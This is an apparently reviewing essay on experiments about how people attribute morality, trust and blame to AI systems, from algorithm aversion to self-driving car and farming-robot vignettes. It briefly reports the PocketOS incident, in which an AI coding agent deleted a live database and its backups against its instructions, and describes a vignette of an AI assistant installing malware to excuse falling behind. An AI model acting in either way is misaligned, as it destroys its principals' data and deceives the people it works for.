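People who think an AI is intelligent tend to think it is moral too. Many AI safety researchers reject this inference. Stuart Armstrong and the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence, meaning the ability to achieve goals, is compatible with almost any goal. A highly intelligent machine might therefore pursue harmful goals very effectively.

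Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with nearly 4,000 British participants to find out what people assume about AI systems. In one, 353 people read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. Participants were told that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as either extremely high or very low. The instructions defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent had. Participants then rated the agent's moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, and its moral motivation, such as concern about avoiding harm and being fair.

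High intelligence raised ratings of both moral competence and moral motivation. The effect on moral competence was very large (partial eta squared = 0.50) and fairly sensible, because a clever system should be better at learning what people consider wrong. The effect on moral motivation was also large (0.16), although nothing in the definition implied that the agent would care about anyone.

In a second study, 362 people rated an agent, either an AI or a human, with very low intelligence, then rated it again after a breakthrough had made it superhuman. Perceived moral motivation rose more for the AI (*d_z* = 1.07) than for the human (0.56). Trust also rose for the AI (1.05) but hardly changed for the human (0.12). The AI's perceived danger fell slightly in this study, but in another, participants expected a more intelligent AI to be more dangerous as well as more trustworthy.

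Before-and-after designs may exaggerate these effects, since participants who answer the same questions twice can guess that their answers are expected to change. The first study avoided this problem by having separate groups read about high and low intelligence. But those readers knew almost nothing else about OmegaAI, so they had little besides its intelligence to base a moral rating on. People who have read news stories about a particular AI system may rely less on its intelligence to judge its morality.

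Myers and Everett concede that more capable models currently tend to match human moral judgments better. They attribute this mainly to deliberate safety training, which a company could reduce or omit. People who infer good moral judgment from a model's capability may therefore be roughly right today, but for the wrong reason.

People who think an AI is intelligent also think it understands norms. None of the nine studies measured blame, but this inference could affect it, because in the path model an agent is a proper target of blame only if it can understand norms. These people may also expect the AI to care about avoiding harm, which would make it harder to excuse a harmful act as ignorance.

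### How people lose confidence after a failure

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) claim that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same error. They introduce the claim with the example of a driver who leaves their usual route to work to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. The driver would probably shrug off the mistake, but might stop trusting a GPS device that had made it.

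In their first study, 361 participants played an admissions officer predicting how well business students would do. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own next ten forecasts or the model's, at a dollar for each accurate one. Across five studies of this kind, with about 2,400 people, the model outperformed the humans, yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than a human.

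These were simple statistical models, and later work has weakened the general claim that people are averse to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion, with a *d* of −0.21. They also conclude that the aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers study it. Their average concerns attitudes to AI in general, so it doesn't refute the narrower finding about what happens after people see an algorithm err.

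*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) provides newer evidence on how people use an AI's advice after it appears to make a mistake. Participants estimated how likely something was to be true, saw an AI's recommendation, and could revise their estimate. The analysis picked out cases in which someone was at least 90% sure, the AI disagreed, and the person barely changed their estimate, which suggests they thought the AI had made an obvious mistake. On the next task, these people revised their estimates in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. The comparison was not randomised, so part of the gap could come from stubborn participants, who would produce more of these cases and also ignore more advice in general. The AI may also have been right in some of these cases, but a perceived mistake is enough to damage confidence.

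### When one AI's behaviour affects the reputation of others

A person who loses confidence in one AI may lose confidence in others. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes 13 vignette experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with over 3,000 people, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. An AI's failure lowered opinions of other AIs more than a human's failure lowered opinions of other humans.

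Manoli and colleagues tested whether the same happens with wrongdoing. In their vignettes, an office assistant either did its work normally or deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The first study, with about 720 people, compared an unnamed chatbot with an unnamed human assistant. The second, with 684, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans.

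| Group that participants rated | After normal work | After wrongdoing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

One bad assistant damaged the reputation of human assistants almost as much as that of chatbot assistants, and the difference could be due to chance. The double standard appeared only in the second study, where Ezal's wrongdoing worsened people's views of AIs in general but not of humans in general. People seem to treat "AIs" as a category about as narrow as an occupation, so one dishonest assistant affects their view of AIs more than their view of humanity.

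Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as all alike because they have little experience of them, whereas they know that humans vary. Opinions of humans may also be more settled and so harder to change, which fits the updating model's prediction that one more event matters less after a long record. AIs may also have had a better reputation to lose, since even after the wrongdoing participants thought AIs in general less likely to act immorally than humans in general (3.61 against 4.15). The study does not show which of these explanations is correct. The researchers also simultaneously changed the name, the size of the group and the number of groups that participants rated, so it is unclear which change produced the difference.

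### Lost trust is different from blame

Dietvorst and colleagues measured which forecaster people would bet on, and Dreyfuss and Raux measured whether people would go back to a chatbot. Neither study measured blame. People's trust in a system depends on what they expect it to do next, but they assign blame based on what they think it could have done when it failed.

An easy mistake can therefore move trust and blame in opposite directions. One observer may think that such a competent system could surely have avoided the mistake, and blame it for that reason. Another may conclude that the system was never competent, which destroys trust but gives less reason for blame, because under the path model people excuse agents that lacked the capacity to prevent the harm. Observers can also explain a person's easy mistake as carelessness. If they are less inclined to explain an AI's mistake that way,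 they may be readier to decide that it was incompetent all along. An experiment could test this by measuring blame as well as perceived competence before and after a failure.

A loss of trust can also change whom people blame for the next failure. After the PocketOS deletion, Jer Crane could argue that the company had been using the best model on the market. Another founder who reads about the case and then gives an AI agent the same access to a live database will find that defence harder to make. If people trust AIs in general less after one fails, using an agent from a different company may not help the second founder much.

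## Whether the AI is thought able to foresee and prevent the harm

Under the path model, an agent had the capacity to prevent a harm if it could both foresee the event and stop it. People may think an AI is good at one of these and poor at the other. A common belief, which goes back at least to a 1951 report on air traffic control, is that machines are faster and more precise than humans, while humans are better at improvising and drawing on experience. Someone who believes this could consider an AI highly competent and blame it heavily for reacting a moment too late, yet excuse it for missing a danger that took insight to anticipate.

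Road accidents are a convenient test because a careful driver can see some dangers coming, while others appear without warning. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments on road accidents at Cardiff University, reported in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*. Under their "capability hypothesis", people assign blame by estimating what that kind of driver could have done in the situation, rather than holding machines to a higher standard everywhere.

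### Five sudden dangers and a bus

In the first experiment, 206 people in the UK imagined being passengers in a car. Half read that the driver was an "advanced autonomous computer system with an impeccable safety record", and half that it was an experienced human with an equally good record. Because the stated records were equal, any difference in blame had to come from what participants already assumed about machines and people.

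Each participant read six scenes: a child running out from between parked cars, a pedestrian crossing the road, a deer jumping out, a tree falling, another car pulling out of a junction, and passengers crossing in front of a stopped bus. Every scene had three endings. In the child scene, the car always swerved and missed the child, then hit nothing, hit a parked car without hurting anyone, or hit a parked car and injured the passenger. After each of the 18 stories, participants rated on an 11-point scale how much the driver or system deserved blame, and how much they would trust it to drive safely in future.

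In five of the six scenes, participants blamed the self-driving car more than the human for doing the same thing (partial eta squared = 0.04, or a *d* of about 0.39). In the bus scene, they blamed the human more, by nearly as much (0.03, or a *d* of about 0.37).

The outcome had a much larger effect than the kind of driver. According to *The Blame Game* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2021), a first report on the same 206 people, the severity of the outcome had a partial eta squared of 0.40, compared with 0.015 for the kind of driver averaged over all the scenes. The self-driving car received extra blame only when it hit something, not after a near miss.

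The bus scene did not fit Zhang and colleagues' prediction that the self-driving car would get more blame in every scene. Passengers who have just left a bus often cross the road, and a watchful driver would slow down before any of them came into view. Observers may think that only a human would anticipate this, and so blame a human who failed to. In the other five scenes the danger came suddenly, and observers may have expected a computer to react faster than a person. *The Blame Game* also reports that participants gave more blame in the bus scene than in the others, which makes sense if they thought the accident was easier to foresee.

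This explanation came after the result and rested on one of six scenes, which may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to foresight.

### Strong and weak warning signs

The second experiment tested the explanation. Another 200 people judged four scenes, each in a version with strong warning signs and a version with weak ones.

| Scene | Strong warning | Weak warning |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the kerb | Faces the road, looks both ways, steps out | Faces away from the road, steps out backwards |
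| Two people at the kerb | Are quarrelling fiercely when one steps out | Are chatting pleasantly when one steps out |
| Pedestrians step out from in front of a stopped vehicle | The vehicle is a bus | The vehicle is a lorry |
| Child at the kerb, while another child runs out from the opposite side | Waves a hand, facing the road | Reads a book |

Participants blamed the self-driving car more than the human driver when the warning signs were weak, but blamed the human more when the signs were strong. Strong signs also tended to raise blame for both, as the path model predicts when a harm is easier to foresee.

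The crossover supports the capability hypothesis only modestly, with a partial eta squared of 0.02 and a *p* value of 0.032, not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test shows that the gap in blame between human and machine changed with the warning signs, but Zhang and colleagues did not report a separate test of whether participants reliably blamed the human more when the signs were strong. Whether the story ended in an accident or a near miss changed the gap more (partial eta squared of 0.09), again with more blame for the self-driving car after accidents.

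The experiment also varied the scene, not the driver's ability. Participants never rated how well they thought a human or a machine would anticipate danger, so beliefs about ability are inferred from the pattern of blame, which has at least one other possible explanation. A human who drives past a furious quarrel without slowing down seems careless. If people are less inclined to think of software as careless, they could blame the human more even if they thought both were equally able to foresee the danger.

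### When the situation is hard

If blame depends on ability in the particular situation, it should also depend on what makes the situation hard. A machine's failure should draw more blame, relative to a human's, when the problem requires quick calculation, and less when a strange situation requires improvisation. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, looked for this pattern and didn't find it.

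In the first study, 198 people each read six stories in which a human or a machine driver made a mistake and crashed. The situations were either simple, which most people handle without trouble, or complex, with added complications. The second study had 317 participants and five stories, and added novel situations, which drivers seldom meet and which require unfamiliar decisions. These are the average ratings for each story in the second study, on scales that run to 100, with human and machine drivers combined.

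| Situation | Difficulty | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 38 | 73 |
| Novel | 47 | 61 |
| Complex | 55 | 47 |

The harder people thought a situation was, the less they blamed the driver. The difference in blame between simple and complex situations has a *d* of about 1.6, one of the largest effects in this literature. The path model predicts this pattern, since a driver in a hard situation is less able to prevent the crash.

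However, difficulty lowered blame for both human and machine drivers. Participants blamed machines more in both studies (*d* of about 0.3). In the second study, they did so in both novel and complex situations, but the comparison for simple situations was inconclusive. They also thought the same situations were harder for a machine than for a human. When asked afterwards how much they had expected a mistake, they gave machines an average rating of 5.35 and humans 5.02. They nevertheless did not excuse machines for finding the situations harder than a human would.

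Franklin and colleagues conclude that a belief that machines drive better cannot explain why people blamed them more. This is a serious objection to any account that attributes the extra blame to high perceived competence, but it depends on a weak measure. Participants gave their expectations after reading five stories that all ended in a crash, and Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that the stories could have influenced the answers. Participants may have started with a higher opinion of machines and lowered it as they read about the crashes.

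Zhang and colleagues reply that difficulty is too crude a variable, since a situation can be hard because it is unfamiliar, visibility is poor or traffic is heavy. This reply is reasonable for the complex situations but less convincing for the novel ones, which Franklin and colleagues included because improvisation is supposed to be a human strength.

People may also expect a machine to meet a higher standard before anyone lets it drive at all. In the path model, this would be a matter of obligation rather than capacity. Someone could think a self-driving car was worse than a human at handling a strange situation and blame it more for that reason, because nobody should have put it on the road. Franklin and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but had no data to test it. It resembles the guess that readers in the taxi experiment by Stojilović and colleagues faulted incapable drivers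 for driving.

### Crossing the line to avoid a crash

Self-driving cars may sometimes need to do what sensible human drivers do, such as crossing a line in the road to avoid something worse. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such decisions, again with UK participants. Each person read nine scenes in which the driver was either a fully autonomous system or a human professional, both with an impeccable safety record. Five were emergencies, such as a deer on the road or a trailer coming loose from the vehicle in front. The other four were less urgent, such as a slow cyclist or a tow truck blocking the lane.

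In the first experiment, the driver crossed a broken white line, which UK law allows when it is safe. In the second, the driver illegally crossed solid double white lines. In the third, the driver obeyed the law and either braked or waited. Half of the participants in each experiment read stories that ended badly, and half read stories that ended well. Every story also described what would have happened if the driver had chosen differently. The alternative was always better than a bad ending and worse than a good one. The table gives the average blame for both kinds of driver together, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the extra blame that the self-driving car received, calculated from the published tests.

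| What the driver did | People | Blame, bad outcome | Blame, good outcome | Extra blame for the self-driving car (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed a broken line (legal) | 129 | 3.92 | 2.15 | 0.35 |
| Crossed double lines (illegal) | 152 | 5.49 | 2.90 | 0.37 |
| Stayed in lane and braked or waited | 171 | 3.54 | 1.52 | 0.39 |

In the first experiment, participants blamed the self-driving car more than the human in the emergencies, but blamed the two about equally in the less urgent scenes (*p* = 0.535). Zhang and colleagues see this as support for the capability hypothesis, reasoning that people expect a computer to plot a safe path faster than a human in an emergency. But the result supports only half of the hypothesis, which also predicts more blame for the human in the less urgent scenes because they call for judgment.

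After the experiment, the researchers also used a statistical analysis of the blame ratings to sort the scenes into emergencies and non-emergencies. This analysis grouped a scene in which a pedestrian steps out from in front of a bus with the emergencies, so the main comparison can't be used to confirm whether that scene still reverses the usual result.

When the driver broke the law, participants blamed the self-driving car more than the human driver (an average of 4.54 versus 3.86), whether or not the situation was urgent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people judge a legal action by how well the driver carried it out, so expected skill matters, but judge an illegal action by whether the driver should have done it at all. They suggest that a machine that breaks a rule is harder to excuse because people think of machines as rule-followers.

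The third experiment counts against this explanation. If people expect machines to follow rules, they should be lenient when a self-driving car stays in its lane to obey the law, so Zhang and colleagues predicted that it would receive less blame than a human driver. Participants instead blamed the self-driving car more, both in emergencies and in other scenes, so it received more blame whether it broke the law or obeyed it.

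The size of the gap hardly changed across the three experiments. In the first it fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.052), but the same gap would have been significant among the 152 people in the second. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the experiments at different times with different samples and did not statistically test the differences between them. They also did not measure the thoughts that their explanation relies on.

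### A general penalty and a situational one

The results of the Cardiff studies and the study by Franklin and colleagues agree better than their conclusions suggest. In most of these comparisons, people assign extra blame to the machine, with a *d* between 0.3 and 0.4. The extra blame appears in simple, strange and urgent situations, whether the machine breaks the rules or obeys them. This looks like a general penalty that beliefs about the machine's ability in the particular situation do not explain. The first Cardiff paper rejected the idea that people hold machines to a higher standard because of the results for the bus scene and the warning signs, but the later experiments make that rejection harder to defend.

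Beliefs about an AI's ability seem to adjust the penalty, plausibly increasing it in emergencies, when people expect a computer to react quickly, and reducing or reversing it when a thoughtful driver could have seen the danger. If so, both research groups are partly right, but this is an interpretation of several small experiments and nobody has tested it directly.

The general penalty may also depend on the choice of scenes. Five of the six scenes in the first Cardiff experiment were sudden dangers, as were five of the nine in the 2026 experiments. A set of mostly scenes like the bus scene might have reversed the average. But Franklin and colleagues also found the penalty in novel situations they had designed to favour humans.

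The *d* values above also somewhat overstate the effect to expect from a single news story. Each participant's score is an average over several stories, which reduces random variation and makes the gap larger relative to the spread of scores. The *d* of 0.16 that Stojilović and colleagues found for first ratings of a single crash may be a better guide.

### Does disliking AI explain the blame?

A simpler explanation for the penalty, based on Alicke's idea of blame validation, is that people blame self-driving cars because they dislike them. If so, participants who distrusted the technology at the start of an experiment should have blamed it most.

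In the first Cardiff experiment, participants in the self-driving group rated their trust in the technology and their willingness to use it before reading any stories. Neither rating predicted blame (correlations between −0.05 and 0.13), but both strongly predicted how much participants would trust the car after the incident (0.50 to 0.62). Similarly, in the three 2026 experiments, correlations between earlier attitudes and blame ranged from −0.15 to 0.19, none of them significant, while those with later trust ranged from 0.44 to 0.61.

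People's trust in a particular self-driving car therefore depended largely on their opinion of self-driving cars in general, whereas their blame depended on what happened. In the bus scene, for example, participants blamed the human more than the machine but still trusted the machine less. In the 2026 experiments, they trusted the human more by about two points out of ten, and urgency did not change that gap.

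The missing correlation is also a problem for the view that high perceived competence increases blame. People who trust self-driving cars presumably think the cars drive well, so they should have blamed the cars more for failing. In the second study by Franklin and colleagues, participants who trusted autonomous vehicles more did blame them slightly more, though trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame. The Cardiff groups were too small to detect an effect of that size. With 103 people in the first experiment's self-driving group, only a correlation of about 0.19 or more would have been significant. Together, these studies are consistent with a weak link between general opinion and blame, but not a strong one.

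This makes sense if blame depends on whether people think the AI has the specific ability needed to avoid the danger. A person may think self-driving cars are excellent drivers overall and still not expect them to foresee that passengers will walk around the front of a bus.

### From imagined crashes to other failures

All these participants judged invented accidents, usually described in a few sentences and sometimes shown in a drawing. They met no victims and saw no news coverage, and in the Cardiff studies they knew from the start that the driver had a spotless record. Real observers often learn about an AI's record only after it has failed, from people with an interest in making it look good or bad. The Cardiff studies also measured blame with a single question, which makes individual ratings less reliable.

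Participants came from online panels. The sample in the first Cardiff experiment was 73% female and had an average age of 31. Other groups may judge differently, although professional training doesn't seem to remove the bias against machines. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) found that judges treated injuries caused by a self-driving car as more serious than the same injuries caused by a human driver.

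Beliefs about what machines are good at also go out of date. The first Cardiff data were published by 2021, before ChatGPT appeared. Zhang and colleagues wrote that people expected humans to be better at reading a complex situation "for now, at least". Many people have since used AI systems that can explain a joke or guess what a vague request means, and they may be less ready to excuse a machine for missing an obvious inference. If so, the machine would lose its advantage in the bus scene.

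Driving is also unusual in that most adults have a clear idea of what it involves and which parts are hard. Few people could say whether a coding agent should have foreseen that deleting one storage volume would also destroy the backups, as happened at PocketOS. Some observers might see a sudden mishap in which a computer should have checked faster than a person, while others might see many warning signs that only an experienced engineer would recognise. The driving studies suggest that these observers would blame the agent differently, but researchers would have to measure what people expect of coding agents to predict which view is more common.

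### Telling people what the AI could do

The main gap in this evidence is that the Cardiff studies and those of Franklin and colleagues did not tell participants whether the driver could have avoided the crash, so participants had to make their own assumptions about the driver's ability.

Stojilović and colleagues came closest to telling participants whether the driver could have prevented the harm, but they described its general driving ability, not whether it could have avoided this particular crash. They think this wording explains why less capable drivers unexpectedly received more blame. The wording also fits their finding that trying to prevent the crash reduced blame more for capable drivers than for incapable ones, perhaps because a skilled driver's effort seemed more genuine or more effective.

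If that is right, general skill and the capacity to prevent a particular harm can have opposite effects on blame. A reputation for skill reassures people that the driver belonged on the road and did its best, but the belief that it could have avoided this crash makes the failure harder to excuse. The darts study doesn't separate these effects, because a player's general skill and the chance of hitting the centre with the next dart are practically the same thing.

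The experiment by Stojilović and colleagues also supports one part of the capability hypothesis. Reading that the crash was unforeseeable lowered blame in much the same way for human and machine drivers, and the initial gap in blame between them disappeared once participants had all the facts. This fits the idea that much of the gap comes from assumptions people make when a story leaves something out. It doesn't fit well with a fixed penalty for machines, which should have remained after participants learned the extra facts.

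A much larger experiment, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho and colleagues, 2026), varied the AI's ability directly. The registered trial included 6,200 people in South Korea and finished in March 2026. Each participant acted as a judge in six traffic accidents at night, watched a short animation of each, and divided responsibility between the two parties. The self-driving car could predict and avoid accidents either about as well as a human or better, depending on the case. Only some cars had the latest safety equipment, such as an infrared camera. For 2,000 of the participants, the researchers replaced the legal terms with everyday language about responsibility.

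The registration describes the design but reports no results. The competing explanations make different predictions. If blame depends on the capacity to prevent the harm, participants should assign more responsibility to the car with superior abilities than to the one that is only as good as a human. If people simply hold machines to a higher standard, both cars should receive about the same share, and more than a human driver would. If a reputation for skill reassures people, the superior car should receive a smaller share than the human-level one.

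The effect of an infrared camera on blame is harder to predict. If a car with one still hits somebody in the dark, it failed to use an ability it had, whereas a car without one could not have seen as well. Lacking the camera excuses the car, though perhaps not the company that left the camera out.

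## Whether the AI is thought to know the risk and to choose

The driving studies concern dangers that an AI could have foreseen. Observers may also conclude that an AI did foresee a danger and went ahead anyway, which lawyers call recklessness. The Model Penal Code, a template for many US states' criminal laws, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Most people would put more blame on a reckless driver who sees a child near the road and doesn't slow down than on a careless one who fails to notice the child.

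Competence can also increase blame by making a system seem reckless. The more a system seems to understand about its work, the more likely observers are to assume that it knew what could go wrong. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, point out that nobody would say a toaster should have known better than to start a fire. It is also doubtful that a toddler can be reckless, but a teenager who plays with matches can be. They wanted to know how sophisticated an AI has to be before people judge it like the teenager.

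### The fertiliser experiment

In one study's story, a farming company called Shill & Co. uses an AI-driven robot, Jarvis, to manage its potato fields. Jarvis is aware of a 20% chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, which could harm people living nearby, and uses it anyway. The 347 US participants each read one of six versions, which combined three levels of sophistication with two outcomes.

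The unsophisticated robot has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. It can barely interact with people and has no theory of mind, or understanding of what others think and feel. The semi-sophisticated robot has the missing concepts, uses language, and forms and tests guesses about people's mental states. The sophisticated robot can do all this and also has something like emotions, such as "distress", which it learns from having a low battery or an overheating motor. Many people become seriously ill in half of the versions, and nobody is harmed in the rest.

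Participants used seven-point scales to rate whether Jarvis knew that the fertiliser would put people's health at risk, whether using it was wrong, and how much blame Jarvis deserved. Kneer and Stuart treated the knowledge rating as a measure of recklessness, because Jarvis always used the fertiliser.

The robot's sophistication had a very large effect on judged recklessness (partial eta squared = 0.347) and a nearly large one on blame (0.131). Judgments differed between the unsophisticated robot and the semi-sophisticated one, but adding emotions made no detectable difference. If the two more sophisticated robots are treated as one group, these effects correspond to a *d* of about 1.5 for recklessness and 0.8 for blame. Whether anyone became ill had no significant effect on how much participants blamed the robot.

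The robot's sophistication did not affect how wrong participants thought it was to use the fertiliser (0.003, *p* = 0.622). Kneer and Stuart find this curious, because it allows for a wrong act that nobody is to blame for. The path model's distinction between judging acts and judging agents makes this less puzzling, since all three robots did the same thing although only two seemed to know what they were doing.

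The effect on recklessness is less impressive than its size suggests. Participants had read that the robot has no concept of human health, so those who denied that it knew people's health was at risk had simply understood the story. The experiment therefore can't show that people infer knowledge of a danger from general competence. The blame result is more informative because the story didn't specify how much blame to assign.

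Kneer and Stuart conclude that theory of mind is the threshold for blame. They suggest that an agent without it may not really know that an act could harm people, because it doesn't know what harm is. But the semi-sophisticated robot gained new concepts, language and theory of mind at once, and any of these could have raised the blame. Jarvis's skill at growing potatoes never varied, so the experiment concerns how much a machine understands, which is related to perceived competence but not the same.

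Today's chatbots can discuss pollution, illness and other people's feelings, so most people would probably place them above the threshold. If the threshold is real, making them more sophisticated might not increase blame much further by this route. This is a guess, because the two cleverer robots differed only in emotions and understood the risk equally well.

### Telling people what the robot knew

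In an earlier experiment, Stuart and Kneer (2021, *Guilty Artificial Minds*) tested more directly how knowledge affects blame. They gave 513 people a similar story in which the fertiliser definitely pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was either a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that "can make its own decisions", and the story stated whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. The weather then determined whether anyone became ill.

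Participants blamed Jarvis much more for polluting knowingly (partial eta squared of 0.219, or a *d* of about 1.06 across the three kinds of agent). They credited the robot with knowledge about as readily as they did the human or the company. Stuart and Kneer offered them more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, or merely had information. Participants did not find these more suitable for the robot than for the other two, so they seemed to mean "knew" literally. However, Stuart and Kneer had told them outright in the story that the robot knew, and some may only have been repeating it.

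The experiment also found what Stuart and Kneer call an inverse outcome effect, in which people blamed the robot less when its fertiliser made people ill than when heavy rain prevented any harm. They suggest that once people are hurt, observers look for a human to hold responsible. The evidence for this effect is weak. The drop in blame was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (*p* = 0.078). In the later experiment, the outcome had no significant effect on blame.

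Observers usually have to infer what an AI knew, because news reports rarely include it. After the PocketOS deletion, they had the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. The agent wrote the confession afterward, so it is weak evidence about what led to the delete command, but a reader could easily take it as proof that the agent knew the rules and chose to break them.

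### Calling a machine autonomous

Recklessness requires a choice as well as knowledge, and people may doubt that a machine makes choices. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes a study in which researchers showed 164 people several workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. Participants usually blamed the human if they had read that the human was operating the robot, and were likely to blame the robot only if they believed it was autonomous.

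Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, tested whether a label alone has this effect. Their first two experiments used brief reports of accidents in 24 settings. In one, a machine is moving a metal rod along a car factory's production line when the rod impales a worker's shoulder. The report called the machine either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" and was otherwise identical. Each participant read eight reports, four with each kind of label, and rated the machine's agency (for example, whether it could exert self-control) and how much blame it deserved.

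The third experiment varied the robot's sophistication instead of the label. Participants read about a humanoid military robot that fires its machine gun during a raid, in circumstances that are "not fully clear", and a civilian girl later dies. The more sophisticated version had better sensors, recognition, navigation and target tracking, and less human oversight. The table shows how much higher the average ratings on seven-point scales were for the "autonomous robot" or the more sophisticated robot.

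| Experiment | People | Perceived agency | Blame for the machine | Blame for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Autonomous robot" or "machine" | 145 | +0.27 | +0.29 | Manager: +0.03 |
| 2. "Autonomous robot" or "machine" | 143 | +0.30 | +0.35 | Not measured |
| 3. More or less sophisticated military robot | 282 | +1.09 | +0.58 | Officer: −0.01; operator: −0.17 |

The label raised perceived agency and blame. The effects were small, about a third of a point, but the reports were otherwise identical. Because the labels differed in two ways, the word "robot" could have had as much effect as "autonomous". The blame score in these two experiments also included an item on whether the machine caused the accident, so it mixed causal responsibility with blame.

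Dawtry and Callan argue that people blame autonomous robots more because they see such robots as having more agency. Agency ratings statistically accounted for about half of the label's effect on blame. They did not test the reverse possibility, that people who already blame a robot attribute more agency to it to justify their judgment, as Alicke's theory of blame validation would predict. The third experiment partly addresses this possibility, because participants rated the robot's agency before they read about the raid. Sophistication raised perceived agency by about one standard deviation (*d* = 0.99) but blame by only a third of one (*d* = 0.33).

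In these studies, whether an AI was thought to have feelings seemed to matter little to blame. Participants in the second experiment thought both robots and machines had almost no capacity for feeling, yet still blamed the robots more. This fits the fertiliser experiment, where the robot's emotions added nothing to the blame.

### Does a smarter machine excuse its owner?

Kneer and Stuart also claim that people shift blame from a company to its robot when the robot is more sophisticated. Participants had rated the company, Shill & Co., on the same three questions. When the robot was more sophisticated, they thought the company knew less about the danger (partial eta squared = 0.036) and had done less wrong in letting the robot manage the fields (0.071). They also blamed the company less, but this effect was small (0.017) and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.055).

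The main problem is how to interpret the result, not that the effect on blame narrowly missed significance, since the effect on wrongness was clearly significant and in the same direction. The questions about wrongness and blame concerned the company's decision to have Jarvis manage the fields, which is a worse decision if the robot has no concept of pollution. The company would then deserve more blame for its own carelessness, whether or not anyone shifted blame to or from the robot.

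If people transferred blame from the company to the robot, those who blamed the robot most should have blamed the company least. Kneer and Stuart do not report whether they did. In Dawtry and Callan's military experiment, people who blamed the robot more blamed the commanding officer slightly less (a correlation of −0.16), but there was no such link for the operator. Making the robot more sophisticated did not significantly lower blame for either human.

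These null results don't rule out a small shift. The fertiliser data imply a drop in company blame with a *d* of about 0.28, but Dawtry and Callan's sample was only large enough to reliably detect a *d* of 0.33 or more. Another limitation is that participants rated the officer and operator on the girl's death rather than on the decision to use an unsophisticated robot.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the fertiliser experiment. For now, the experiment is reasonable evidence that people fault a company for giving a job to a machine that doesn't understand the risks, but it doesn't give much reason to think a company can escape blame by buying a smarter one.

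### Why the causes are hard to separate

People usually see a more sophisticated machine as more autonomous and more like a mind. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) told 254 people about an imaginary office assistant called Corion. In one version, Corion acted independently and stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the other, it couldn't turn itself on. People thought the autonomous version had much more of a mind (*d* = 1.47) and a greater capacity to sense and feel (*d* = 1.30) than the other version, although the description concerned only its independence.

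In a second experiment, with 256 people, the description gave Corion feelings instead, which made it seem more autonomous (*d* = 1.64). Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier work in which people rated AI as more competent when they perceived it as more autonomous. Researchers who describe an AI as autonomous may therefore also make it seem more competent, and it is equally plausible that describing it as competent makes it seem more autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues did not measure how much participants would blame Corion, so their results reveal a problem with the blame experiments but don't show how much it matters.

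Some evidence suggests that autonomy itself affects blame. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave an autonomous robot more blame or credit even when its autonomy did not directly contribute to the task. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes by two-member teams that process bank loans. In one experiment, 602 people divided responsibility between an employee and a teammate, who was either an AI or another human.

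Participants assigned the employee about 12 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI. They also thought the employee had more autonomy relative to an AI teammate than to a human one, and this accounted statistically for 44% of the extra responsibility. In a separate experiment with 601 people, the degree to which participants saw the teammate as having a mind did not explain the effect. In another with 302 people, participants thought human-AI teams and all-human teams performed about equally well, so low opinions of the AI's competence probably weren't the reason either.

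These results suggest that people can see an AI as competent and still not hold it responsible if they think it only carries out instructions. However, participants rated the AI's autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their earlier judgment.

Mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues also considered how much freedom the AI had. Of the 190 participants in this analysis, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One of them gave an AI 65% of the fault for deleting business data and complained that it hadn't checked with anyone first. Another gave it 35% in the same case, because it could delete the files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

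A general belief that AI can plan and control itself hardly predicted who blamed the AI (a correlation of 0.12, which could be due to chance). Participants rated the AI systems they use in daily life, and they may have seen the AI in the story differently. The scale used to measure this belief was also short and not very reliable, which tends to make correlations look weaker than they are.

Apparent effort also influences blame. Stuart and Kneer cite a study by van der Woerdt and Haselager in which people blamed robots more, and attributed more agency to them, when the robots seemed to fail through lack of effort rather than lack of ability.

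### The missing experiment

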